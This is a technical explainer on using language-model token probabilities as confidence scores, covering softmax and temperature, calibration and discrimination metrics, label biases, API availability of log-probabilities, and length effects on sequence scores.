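# Token probabilities as a measure of a language model's confidence, and their limits

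## What does a token probability measure, and what makes a confidence score good?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers one token at a time, calculating new probabilities after adding each token to the text.

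A language model computes token probabilities whenever it generates an answer, while someone has to elicit or interpret every other signal of its confidence (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). This clear advantage makes token probabilities a tempting measure of confidence. If a model answers "Yes" and its probability for "Yes" was 0.95, the answer can be read as 95% sure. Developers use such scores to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. Recent finance research calls a score computed this way, without asking the model how sure it is, inner confidence. Declared confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when a user does ask.

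A token probability of 95% doesn't by itself justify saying that the model is "95% sure" of its answer. That reading treats the probability of the text as the probability that the text is true, and it assumes that "95% sure" has only one meaning.

### From text to probabilities

The model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal summary of the context. A final layer converts that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. For token k with score xₖ:

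pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive and keeps the tokens in the same ranking. Dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting the user controls.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. For simplicity, assume that only three single-token answers matter: "Canberra" with a score of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "Melbourne" with 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2, but the ranking stays the same. The top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, and all tokens approach equal probability as it grows without limit.

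The same model's "confidence" in the same answer to the same question can therefore range from 0.51 to 0.87 depending only on the temperature. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) makes the strong claim that choosing a different temperature effectively means using a different language model. The philosophical paper *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) suggests using the training temperature, typically 1, to make the choice less arbitrary. This is a sensible way to standardize the number, but it doesn't establish what the number is useful for.

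### Picking a token

A decoding method chooses each token of an answer from the model's probability distribution, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss a better answer, because a highly probable continuation sometimes follows a less probable first token. Beam search reduces that risk by extending several partial answers at once and keeping the one with the highest overall probability, but it cannot guarantee the best answer either.

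Other methods draw the next token at random. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the set is smaller when most of the probability is on a few tokens.

The random methods make confidence harder to read from the output, because they sometimes pick an answer other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example would answer "Sydney" about a quarter of the time, and a log of its answers would record that wrong answer with a probability of 0.24. Under greedy decoding, it would always answer "Canberra".

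Two teams could report token probabilities for the same model on the same questions and be reporting different quantities, because of a software setting. vLLM, a program for running language models, returns log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities). By default, it computes them from the model's raw output, before applying temperature or any penalties, so they may differ from the probabilities used to sample the tokens. Developers can change a setting to get the processed values instead.

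### A probability of what?

Taken literally, a token probability is the model's estimate of how likely a token is to come next, given all the text before it, not how likely a statement is to be true. *Are language models rational?* (2024), another philosophical paper, makes the same distinction, arguing that the probability applies to a token appearing in a text rather than to a proposition that someone could believe. The paper allows that further training which rewards truthful answers may change what a model's internal states are for. The output is still a distribution over tokens after such training.

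Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to show that the difference can matter a lot. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the model is completing a story about a coin toss, its probability for "heads" should match how often writers put "heads" there, which may not be 60%. If the prompt asks for a prediction of a toss nobody has seen, always answering "heads" will be right most often, so the ideal probability is 1. The coin's chance of heads is 0.6 in both cases. All three numbers are correct for some purpose, but only 0.6 is the chance that the answer "heads" turns out right.

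Text can mislead about ordinary facts too. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow.

They conclude that reading token probabilities as probabilities of events is "a category error", and that users should have the model state its probabilities instead. They also present the opposing view, that token probabilities are reliable enough for this purpose, perhaps after a simple transformation. They show that a match between token probability and truth requires special conditions, such as training text made up of faithful reports, but not that the match is poor in practice. An indirect measure can still be useful, as when people read temperature from the expansion of liquid in a thermometer. Whether token probabilities track correctness well enough to be useful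 has to be measured, and later sections cover the measurements and the reasons behind them.

Confidence is also harder to measure because one meaning can have many phrasings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of the patient. A model might assign these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most probable phrase changes and the top probability falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but the urgent meaning has a total probability of 0.60 in both cases. A confidence score based only on the top phrase would therefore understate how much of the distribution points to urgency. Even the total may differ from the actual chance that the patient is urgent. In Dixon's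 illustration, checking against known cases lowers it from 0.60 to 0.51.

### What a user may want to know

Suppose a user asks a model who won the men's football World Cup in 2018, and the model answers "France", giving that token a probability of 0.99. The user may want to know whether this answer is right, which it is. The user may instead want to know how often the model would be right on similar new questions, such as who will win the next few tournaments, and the 0.99 is nearly worthless for estimating that. Or the user may want to know whether the model worked out the answer from information in the prompt or reproduced something from its training text.

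People often treat a good record on old questions as a forecast of performance on new ones. Two terms help distinguish the two. A recalled answer is one that a model reproduces from specific training text rather than working it out from the input. Contamination is the presence in the training data of test questions, their answers, or the outcomes those questions concern. Contamination makes recall possible but does not prove that any given answer was recalled.

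Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a related distinction between knowing when to believe an output and knowing what evidence supports it. They leave the second to attribution methods, which try to find the training examples that most influenced an answer, and consider those methods less mature than the ones for judging confidence scores.

The standard ways of judging a confidence score use only the score for each answer and whether that answer was right. If one model recalled every answer in a test and another worked every answer out, they would get the same result on every measure described below, as long as they had the same scores and got the same questions right.

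### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than a single score, because each answer is either right or wrong.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and each bin has a gap between its average score and its share of right answers. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and its best possible value is zero.

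If ten answers all score 0.7 and seven are right, they fall into one bin whose average score and success rate are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. The scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help separate the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general complaint that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can get a perfect result by giving every answer that number as its score. The paper is criticizing a literature that treats calibration as the main test of a confidence score, and on this point the complaint seems hard to answer.

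ECE also depends on the bins, which researchers choose differently. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses fifteen, while *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven, one of them only for scores of exactly 1. Nor does ECE show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models and several sets of questions, they found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, which is nine points of overconfidence. These were confidences the models declared, not token probabilities. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a difference the average doesn't show.

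A model can thus be well calibrated on a whole test set but badly calibrated on parts of it. In the audit, one model had an ECE of 0.110 over all its Portuguese test items, but 0.312 on the worst of the test's scenarios. Some of that difference is probably noise, since scenarios with as few as 30 items were counted and small samples inflate ECE. But a user who cares about one kind of question should want the ECE for that kind.

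### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

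The ten answers that all scored 0.7 form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the seven right answers instead scored 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.95, the right answer would have the higher score in every pair and the AUROC would be 1. But the scores would be severely overconfident, because they would average 0.978 when only 70% of the answers are right. Answers that score 0.95 should be wrong about one time in twenty, and here all three are wrong.

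| | All ten scored 0.7 | Right 0.99, wrong 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.978 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.271 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers scored 0.97 or more | none | 7, all right |

(With fifty bins instead of ten, the ECE in the right-hand column becomes 0.292. Nothing about the answers has changed.)

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected Brier score. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is the extent to which answers with different scores have different success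 rates, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. This makes the Brier score more complete than ECE or AUROC, but harder to interpret. In the table, the scores that are all 0.7 have the better Brier score because three confident errors greatly raise the average in the right-hand column, although most people who had to act on the answers would rather have the scores on the right.

Researchers disagree about which property to prioritize. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match the actual probability of being correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC for the same reason, since the confidence signals it studies are on scales that don't correspond to probabilities and only their order can be compared.

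Poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration, which can be repaired. With enough answers of known correctness, a developer can learn that a score of 0.99 means "right" and 0.95 means "wrong", and relabel the scores accordingly. But if ten answers all have the same score, relabelling can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Calibration still matters a great deal to anyone who needs the number itself, for instance to decide how much money to put behind a forecast.

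### Answering only above a threshold

The most common practical use of a confidence score is selective answering. The developer sets a threshold, accepts answers that score above it, and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. Raising the threshold should lower the error rate among accepted answers, but the system then accepts fewer of them. Researchers plot this tradeoff as a risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate among accepted answers and coverage is the share of questions the system answers.

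When answers scoring below a threshold are rejected, only the ranking of the scores determines how many errors can be removed for a given number of right answers lost. If right answers score 0.99 and wrong ones score 0.95, a threshold of 0.97 removes every error and keeps every right answer, even if the scores are overconfident. If all ten answers score 0.7, a threshold can only accept all of them or none.

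Real scores fall in between, so filtering out wrong answers can also remove many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which the score is well calibrated and a quarter of the answers are wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. By the paper's estimate, this loss becomes negligible (below 5%) only once AUROC reaches about 0.95, which is higher than the AUROC of any method it found for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

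Recalibration does little to improve how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the tradeoff between errors and coverage. Temperature scaling, a popular method that picks one temperature to make a model's scores fit its success rates, can change the order when there are more than two possible answers. *EpiCaR* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is therefore true for two possible answers but not in general. Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 on one question, while on another the leader has 0.48 and four rivals have 0.13 each. Halving the temperature moves the first leader to 0.51 and the second to 0.77, which reverses their order. The gains from such reordering are small in practice.

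A high threshold also doesn't guarantee that any one answer is correct. In the audit of decision models, one system made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers it scored at 0.97 or more. The audit presents this as a sign that confidence can rank cases but cannot certify them. That is fair, although the system made fewer errors than its scores implied, since as many as 25 would have been consistent with good calibration at 0.97.

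The harder problem is that a threshold is set on one group of questions and then used on another. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that even after recalibration, wrong answers can still get high scores when the inputs differ from those used for the adjustment. Contamination can create such a difference unnoticed. If the training data contained the answers to the questions used to set the threshold, the accuracy above it may largely reflect recall, and there is little reason to expect the same accuracy on questions whose answers the model has never seen.

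## How is a confidence score read off a one-token answer?

One-token answers are the easiest to score because the probabilities at a single position cover the whole answer. Researchers usually get a one-token answer by offering the model a few fixed labels, such as "A" for good news and "B" for bad news, and then turn the labels' probabilities into a score.

Two finance papers use this method. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether news items were good or bad for a company's share price. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave a similar task to Meta's downloadable model Llama-3.3-70B. They also asked it whether a share price had gone up or down on a given date, and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

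### From label probabilities to a score

The prompt has to restrict the answer to the labels. Chen and colleagues tell the model to write only a letter, A or B, with no bolding or other formatting. Without the ban on bolding, the first token might be an asterisk instead of a letter. The labels should also start with different tokens, because a program that reads only the first token can't distinguish labels that share it.

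The program reads the labels' probabilities before the decoding method picks a token, so the result doesn't depend on which token is picked. Gao and colleagues run Llama through vLLM, limit the output to one token and request the log-probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens. The exponential function turns a log-probability back into a probability, so −0.478 becomes 0.62.

One label can have several spellings. Many models, for example, have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.07, and the two spellings of "B" have 0.29 and 0.02. Adding the probabilities for each label gives p(A) = 0.62 and p(B) = 0.31. The remaining 0.07 belongs to other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence.

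Gao and colleagues checked how much probability they would miss by looking up only the exact labels. On average, the three labels together held 1.00 of the probability (to two decimals) in the share-price question and 0.96 in a similar question about companies' capital spending. The rest was on variants such as "Up", and merging these with the labels made no material difference.

Synonyms are harder to merge because someone has to decide which words mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model completing "The stock market is expected to" with either "rise" or "increase". Their general measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out:

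H = −Σ p ln p

If "rise" and "increase" each have a probability of 0.4 and "fall" has 0.2, the entropy is 1.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Merging the two synonyms into one answer with a probability of 0.8 lowers the entropy to 0.50. Merging never raises the entropy. Chen and colleagues suggest finding synonyms with a dictionary or by clustering words with similar meanings, but their experiments avoid synonyms by using letters as answers.

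The next step is to renormalise, which means dividing each label's probability by the labels' total so that they add up to 1:

p(A) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31) = 0.667

Chen and colleagues then define inner confidence as the distance between this probability and one half:

C = |p − ½| = |0.667 − 0.5| = 0.167

The entropy of the probabilities 0.667 and 0.333 is 0.64 nats. The maximum for two answers is 0.69, so by this measure the model is close to undecided.

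Renormalising hides how much probability the labels had originally. Labels with probabilities of 0.062 and 0.031 would also give a score of 0.667, even though 91% of the probability was on other tokens. Anyone who publishes renormalised scores should also publish the labels' original total probability.

### Why distance from one half works for two answers

Chen and colleagues prove that with two possible answers, inner confidence, |p − ½|, ranks predictions in exactly the reverse order of entropy. Swapping the two answers' probabilities changes neither quantity, so it is enough to look at p between 0.5 and 1. In that range, inner confidence is p − 0.5, which rises with p. The slope of entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative when p is above one half, so entropy falls as inner confidence rises.

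Gao and colleagues also use the term inner confidence, which they credit to Chen and colleagues, but they apply it to the probability of the chosen label. With two labels, when the model chooses the more probable one, that probability equals C + 0.5. Both scores rank answers in the same order, so AUROC and the tradeoff in selective answering don't change. The chosen label's probability is easier to use because it can be compared directly with the share of answers that are right, as calibration requires, and a C of 0.45 would first have to be converted to 0.95.

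Chen and colleagues use only the ranking of their scores, partly because GPT-4o's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Under six variants of the news prompt, average inner confidence was between 0.476 and 0.485, close to the maximum of 0.5. They point out that even the small difference between 0.490 and 0.499 can be informative. Those scores correspond to probabilities of 0.990 and 0.999, so the rejected label is ten times as probable at 0.490 as at 0.499. They find that news classifications with higher scores are right more often.

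### Why it fails for more than two

The two definitions no longer agree when there are more than two possible answers. A chosen answer with a probability of 0.95 is 0.45 away from one half, and so is one with a probability of 0.05. The formula therefore gives the same high confidence to a near-certain answer and to one that the model gave barely more probability than many others.

The table compares some possible distributions. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities.

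| Probabilities of the answers | Chosen answer | Distance from ½ | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Twenty answers at 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.24 |

The fault also occurs with only three answers. A leading answer with probability 0.40 gets a better score than one with probability 0.50, which gets the worst possible score.

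Chen and colleagues state the assumption behind the formula, that all the other answers can count as a single outcome. They consider this valid when the task has two answers, or when the others all lead to the same decision. Their example is a trader who buys a stock only if the model answers "positive" and does nothing if it answers "negative", "neutral" or "uncertain".

That assumption justifies adding the other answers together, but it doesn't make the score valid when p is below one half. If the only outcomes are "positive" and "not positive", a probability of 0.05 for "positive" means the model strongly favours "not positive". The score of 0.45 then measures the model's confidence in the opposite of the chosen answer.

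Their main experiment avoids the problem because there are only two labels and they take the one with at least half of the renormalised probability. But they also use the formula when they ask GPT-4o to recall a stock index's daily return and answer with only a number. They argue that this is a two-way question too, since the number either matches the true return or doesn't. But the model is choosing among many numbers, and its best guess can easily have a probability below one half. A number such as 0.1 may also take three tokens, in which case they multiply the tokens' probabilities. Three tokens with a probability of 0.37 each give a product of about 0.05, and so an inner confidence of 0.45. The average score of about 0.25 that they report for inaccurate numbers is also hard to interpret, because it could come from probabilities near 0.75, near 0.25 or a mixture.

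The chosen answer's probability doesn't have this fault, and it is the natural default for more than two labels. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for multiple-choice questions about images, after renormalising over all the options, and adds the margin and the entropy as further signals. These two can rank answers differently by certainty, as the last two rows of the table show. The margin is much larger in the last row, but the entropy is lower in the row above it, where only two answers have much probability. With only two possible answers, all of these measures give the same ranking, so the choice between them matters only when there are more.

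### Biases toward letters and positions

A label's probability also depends on factors unrelated to the question. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two. Token-level bias favours a particular label, perhaps because "A" is more common than "D" in English text. Positional bias favours a place in the list, such as the last option, which the model has read most recently.

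Models were tested for such biases on that benchmark by moving the correct answer through all four positions. Some models avoided option D. Because D was always the last option, the test can't show whether they avoided the letter or the position. Average accuracy over the four versions was very close to accuracy on the original test, where the correct answers were spread about evenly over the letters. A bias can thus raise or lower the confidence score of every answer while barely changing accuracy on the whole test.

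*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position by also listing the options in the order D, C, B, A. On hard questions, the model LLaVA-v1.5-13B picked "A" nearly three times as often as expected, wherever "A" stood in the list. On easy questions its choices were balanced. This bias is a problem for a confidence score because it is strongest on hard questions, where the model is most likely to be wrong and users most need the score to be low. Another model, InternVL2_5-8B, had only a slight bias toward "A" on hard questions.

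The strength of this bias depends on the model. *MORABLES* (2025), a test on the morals of fables, found little or no such bias in GPT-4o, which is reassuring for the news experiment, where "A" always means good news. But Llama 3.3 seemed to favour the second option, and DeepSeek V3 picked the last one less often. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models are less biased and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces the bias in almost all models. Worked examples in the prompt can increase the bias, even for the large DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because some letters are the correct answer more often than others in the examples. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence of a bias toward "A" in 43 models and concludes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't eliminate the bias. This is consistent with the finding that such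 reasoning reduces it.

The most dependable way to correct for a model's preference for certain answer letters is to ask the same question several times with the options in different places. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rotates four options through the four letters and adds up each option's log-probabilities. If the preference for a letter adds the same amount to its log-probability whichever option it labels, every option's total includes the same bias, which cancels when the options are compared.

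In the earlier example, "A" meant good news and had a renormalised probability of 0.667. Suppose a second prompt uses "B" for good news, and "B" gets 0.40. Averaging the two results on the logarithmic scale gives good news a probability of 0.54. Inner confidence drops from 0.167 to 0.036, so most of the original score came from the model's preference for the letter "A". This method needs one query for each arrangement of the labels. A developer who can see the probabilities may instead estimate the bias and correct for it, but *GYROval* notes that commercial services rarely expose these probabilities, which leaves reordering as the only workable option for models that return only text.

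Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, raise a related concern that a label can get a high probability because it is common and not because the model has understood the input. They propose multiplying entropy by (1 − prior)², where the prior is how common the label is, and taking the logarithm of the product. At an entropy of 0.5, the product is 0.405 for a label with a prior of 0.1 and 0.045 for one with a prior of 0.7. So the formula makes common labels look more certain, when correcting overconfidence in them should make them look less certain. It makes more sense for their other aim of spotting risky answers in rare classes. They report that using it to choose examples for prompts, and to decide when to look up outside information, raised average accuracy by about 6%. This result supports using the formula to design prompts, but doesn't show that it corrects overconfidence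 in common labels.

### When the first token isn't the answer

The procedure assumes that the model starts its reply with a label. A chatbot may instead start with "Sure" or "I cannot", and the program will still find a small probability for each label at that position. The most probable label there may differ from the one the model goes on to write.

Reading an answer from first-token probabilities made more sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the options instead. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, made the written replies usable. The paper shows Llama2-7b-Chat giving the highest first-token probability to one option but choosing another in its text. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test,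 the written answers were generally more accurate. *My Answer is C* (2024) concludes that first-token scores "heavily misrepresent" the written answers of instruction-tuned models, and that the scores are more sensitive to prompt format and more biased toward particular options. It especially cautions against relying on them for sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer.

These papers tested models that are now old, and the 1.00 and 0.96 that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that a strict prompt largely solves the problem for a capable model. The problem still occurs in some models, however. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measured the total probability of the four answer letters in two small models on 60 questions. After continued training, the total fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in one model and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the other, because the models now tended to begin their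 replies with a sentence instead of a letter. Renormalising over the four letters would still have produced ordinary-looking scores.

The researchers fixed this by asking the question in plain language and starting the reply with "The best course of action is option", so that a letter was the natural next token. A developer who can't supply the start of a reply can let the model finish writing and check whether its written answer matches the label that had the highest probability.

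### Short lists and unstable digits

Services that provide log-probabilities usually return them only for the most probable tokens. If a label is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but can't be higher than the last listed token's. If that token's probability is 0.00001, the missing value doesn't matter for most purposes. If the list has only five places, spelling variants of one label may take all of them and leave no room for another label that matters.

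A short list also distorts entropy. Chen and colleagues suggest renormalising over the listed tokens, which works well when they hold nearly all of the probability. But suppose five listed tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and hundreds of others share the remaining 0.5. Renormalising doubles each listed token to 0.2 and gives an entropy of 1.61 nats however widely the other half is spread, so the answer looks more certain than it was.

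The probabilities can vary slightly between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero. Computers round sums, so (a + b) + c may differ in the last digits from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor adding many numbers in parallel doesn't always add them in the same order. Chen and colleagues treat this as noise that a large sample averages out, and Gao and colleagues checked that it had a negligible effect on their results. Both are probably right about averages over thousands of news items, but the noise could still change a decision about a single answer close to a threshold.

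Chen and colleagues worry more about quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. A value of 0.1234567 might become 0.12 or 0.125. This rounding can shift the same scores in the same direction on every run, so repeating the question doesn't average out the error, as it would with random noise. When most scores lie between 0.47 and 0.50, even small shifts can change their order.

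### Which models still provide the probabilities

Token probabilities are mostly no longer available for the newest commercial models, although several papers from 2026 describe them as easy to get. Chen and colleagues call them standard outputs of most private and open-source models. Dang and colleagues say they are "readily accessible via standard APIs" (the interfaces through which programs use a model), and Gao and colleagues write in the June 2026 version of their paper that the major closed providers expose them.

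OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers cannot avoid the restriction by turning the reasoning off, since the guide tells those who used a reasoning effort of "none" with earlier models to choose "low" instead.

*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that no OpenAI reasoning model had provided log-probabilities since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a GPT-5 series error message that reasoning models don't support them. But a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 did return them with reasoning effort set to "none". The list of log-probabilities came back empty when the user also required the answer to follow a fixed data format, which is one way to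 restrict a model to a few labels.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. It doesn't return an error, so a developer may not notice that the values are missing. Thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning, is on by default in the Claude 5 models.

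Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models and later withdrew them from the 3.X series. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. It covered the chosen token and its top alternatives. In 2026 a user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had worked with Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then suddenly stopped. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the change was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply didn't cover models after the 3.X series.

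| Models | Log-probabilities | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | No |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, by users' reports | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No, after an earlier period of support | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Not stated |
| Downloadable models run with vLLM | Yes | Yes |

Downloadable models are the dependable option because whoever runs the model can read its probabilities directly. Gao and colleagues chose Llama because other researchers can rerun the same version, whereas a company may change or retire a model it hosts.

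Even with full access, a reasoning model's label probability has a narrower meaning, because the model computes it after writing its reasoning. It is the probability of the label given that particular reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the news is good", the label for good news will probably get a very high probability, even if half of all runs would have reached the other answer.

A developer without access to log-probabilities can still estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives that answer. This is expensive and imprecise. With 100 runs, an estimate near 0.667 has a standard error of about 0.05, and telling 0.990 from 0.999 reliably would take many hundreds of runs.

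## How is a score built for a longer answer?

When a model answers "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", it gives a probability to every token in the sentence, and a confidence score has to combine them. Herbold and Lemmerich describe the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token and has that token's probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer is one path through the tree. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the sequence probability, the model's probability of writing exactly that answer. "It is Edinburgh" means the same thing but is a different path with a different probability.

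The product of token probabilities should include the special token that ends the answer. Otherwise, the score for "Edinburgh" is the total probability of all answers that start with that word, including "Edinburgh is not the capital".

### Five ways to combine the probabilities

Sequence probability can only fall as an answer gets longer, because each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, called the length-normalised probability. For an answer of n tokens, this is the nth root of their product. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability.

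*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on computer code, including three other ways of scoring a single answer. The minimum token probability is the lowest in the answer, used on the theory that one doubtful token can make the whole answer unreliable. The probability margin score averages the margin at each position, and mean token entropy averages the entropy at each position, both calculated as for a one-token answer.

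The table applies all five to a short answer with one doubtful token and a longer answer with none.

| Score | Formula | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Twenty tokens at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.146 | 0.36 |
| Length-normalised probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Minimum token probability | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Probability margin | (1/n) Σ (top pᵢ − second pᵢ) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
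| Mean token entropy | (1/n) Σ Hᵢ | 0.65 nats | 0.20 nats |

(The last two rows depend on the tokens the model didn't choose. The example assumes a single rival at each confident position, and four rivals with 0.2 each at the doubtful one.)

All five scores rate the longer answer as more certain, but this agreement depends on its length. If it had 38 tokens at 0.95 instead of twenty, its sequence probability would be 0.142, slightly below the short answer's, although none of its tokens is doubtful. Routine tokens can also raise the geometric mean, or length-normalised probability, of an answer that contains a doubtful token. Adding sixteen tokens at 0.99 to the short answer raises this score from 0.62 to 0.90. The minimum stays at 0.20, but it ignores the other tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an improbable one.

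Only the first score is the probability of an event, that of the model producing that exact text. A length-normalised probability of 0.95 doesn't mean that something has a 95% chance of happening. It may still rank answers well, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches a success rate.

"Mean token entropy" also has two meanings. In the table it describes one answer. Chen and colleagues use it for the entropy over all possible answers of length n, divided by n. Nobody can list all those answers, so they suggest sampling M of them, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 and calculating the entropy of those. Dividing by n should make different lengths comparable, but the entropy of M answers can't exceed ln M however long they are, so the division makes long answers look certain. With ten samples, the result is at most 0.46 nats for five-token answers and 0.023 for hundred-token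 answers.

### Length

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly these scores depend on length. They had the downloadable model Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems, then fitted a straight line to uncertainty against answer length. For translation from German to English, the slope was 0.445 for sequence probability, so longer translations looked much less certain. Perplexity and mean token entropy average over the tokens to remove the effect of length, but both slightly overcorrected, with slopes of −0.076 and −0.113.

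The quality of the translations hardly changed with length, so these trends are a fault in the scores. The paper doesn't explain the overcorrection. One plausible reason is that long texts contain many tokens that are nearly certain given the tokens before them, such as the second half of a name.

The proposed correction is simple. The fitted line predicts an answer's uncertainty from its length alone, and subtracting that prediction leaves the part that length doesn't explain:

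corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (α × length + β)

Vashurin and colleagues judged the result by rejecting the least certain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. The best score for Llama on German-to-English translation rose from 0.48 to 0.56. The gains were small or absent for some other tasks, including translation from Finnish.

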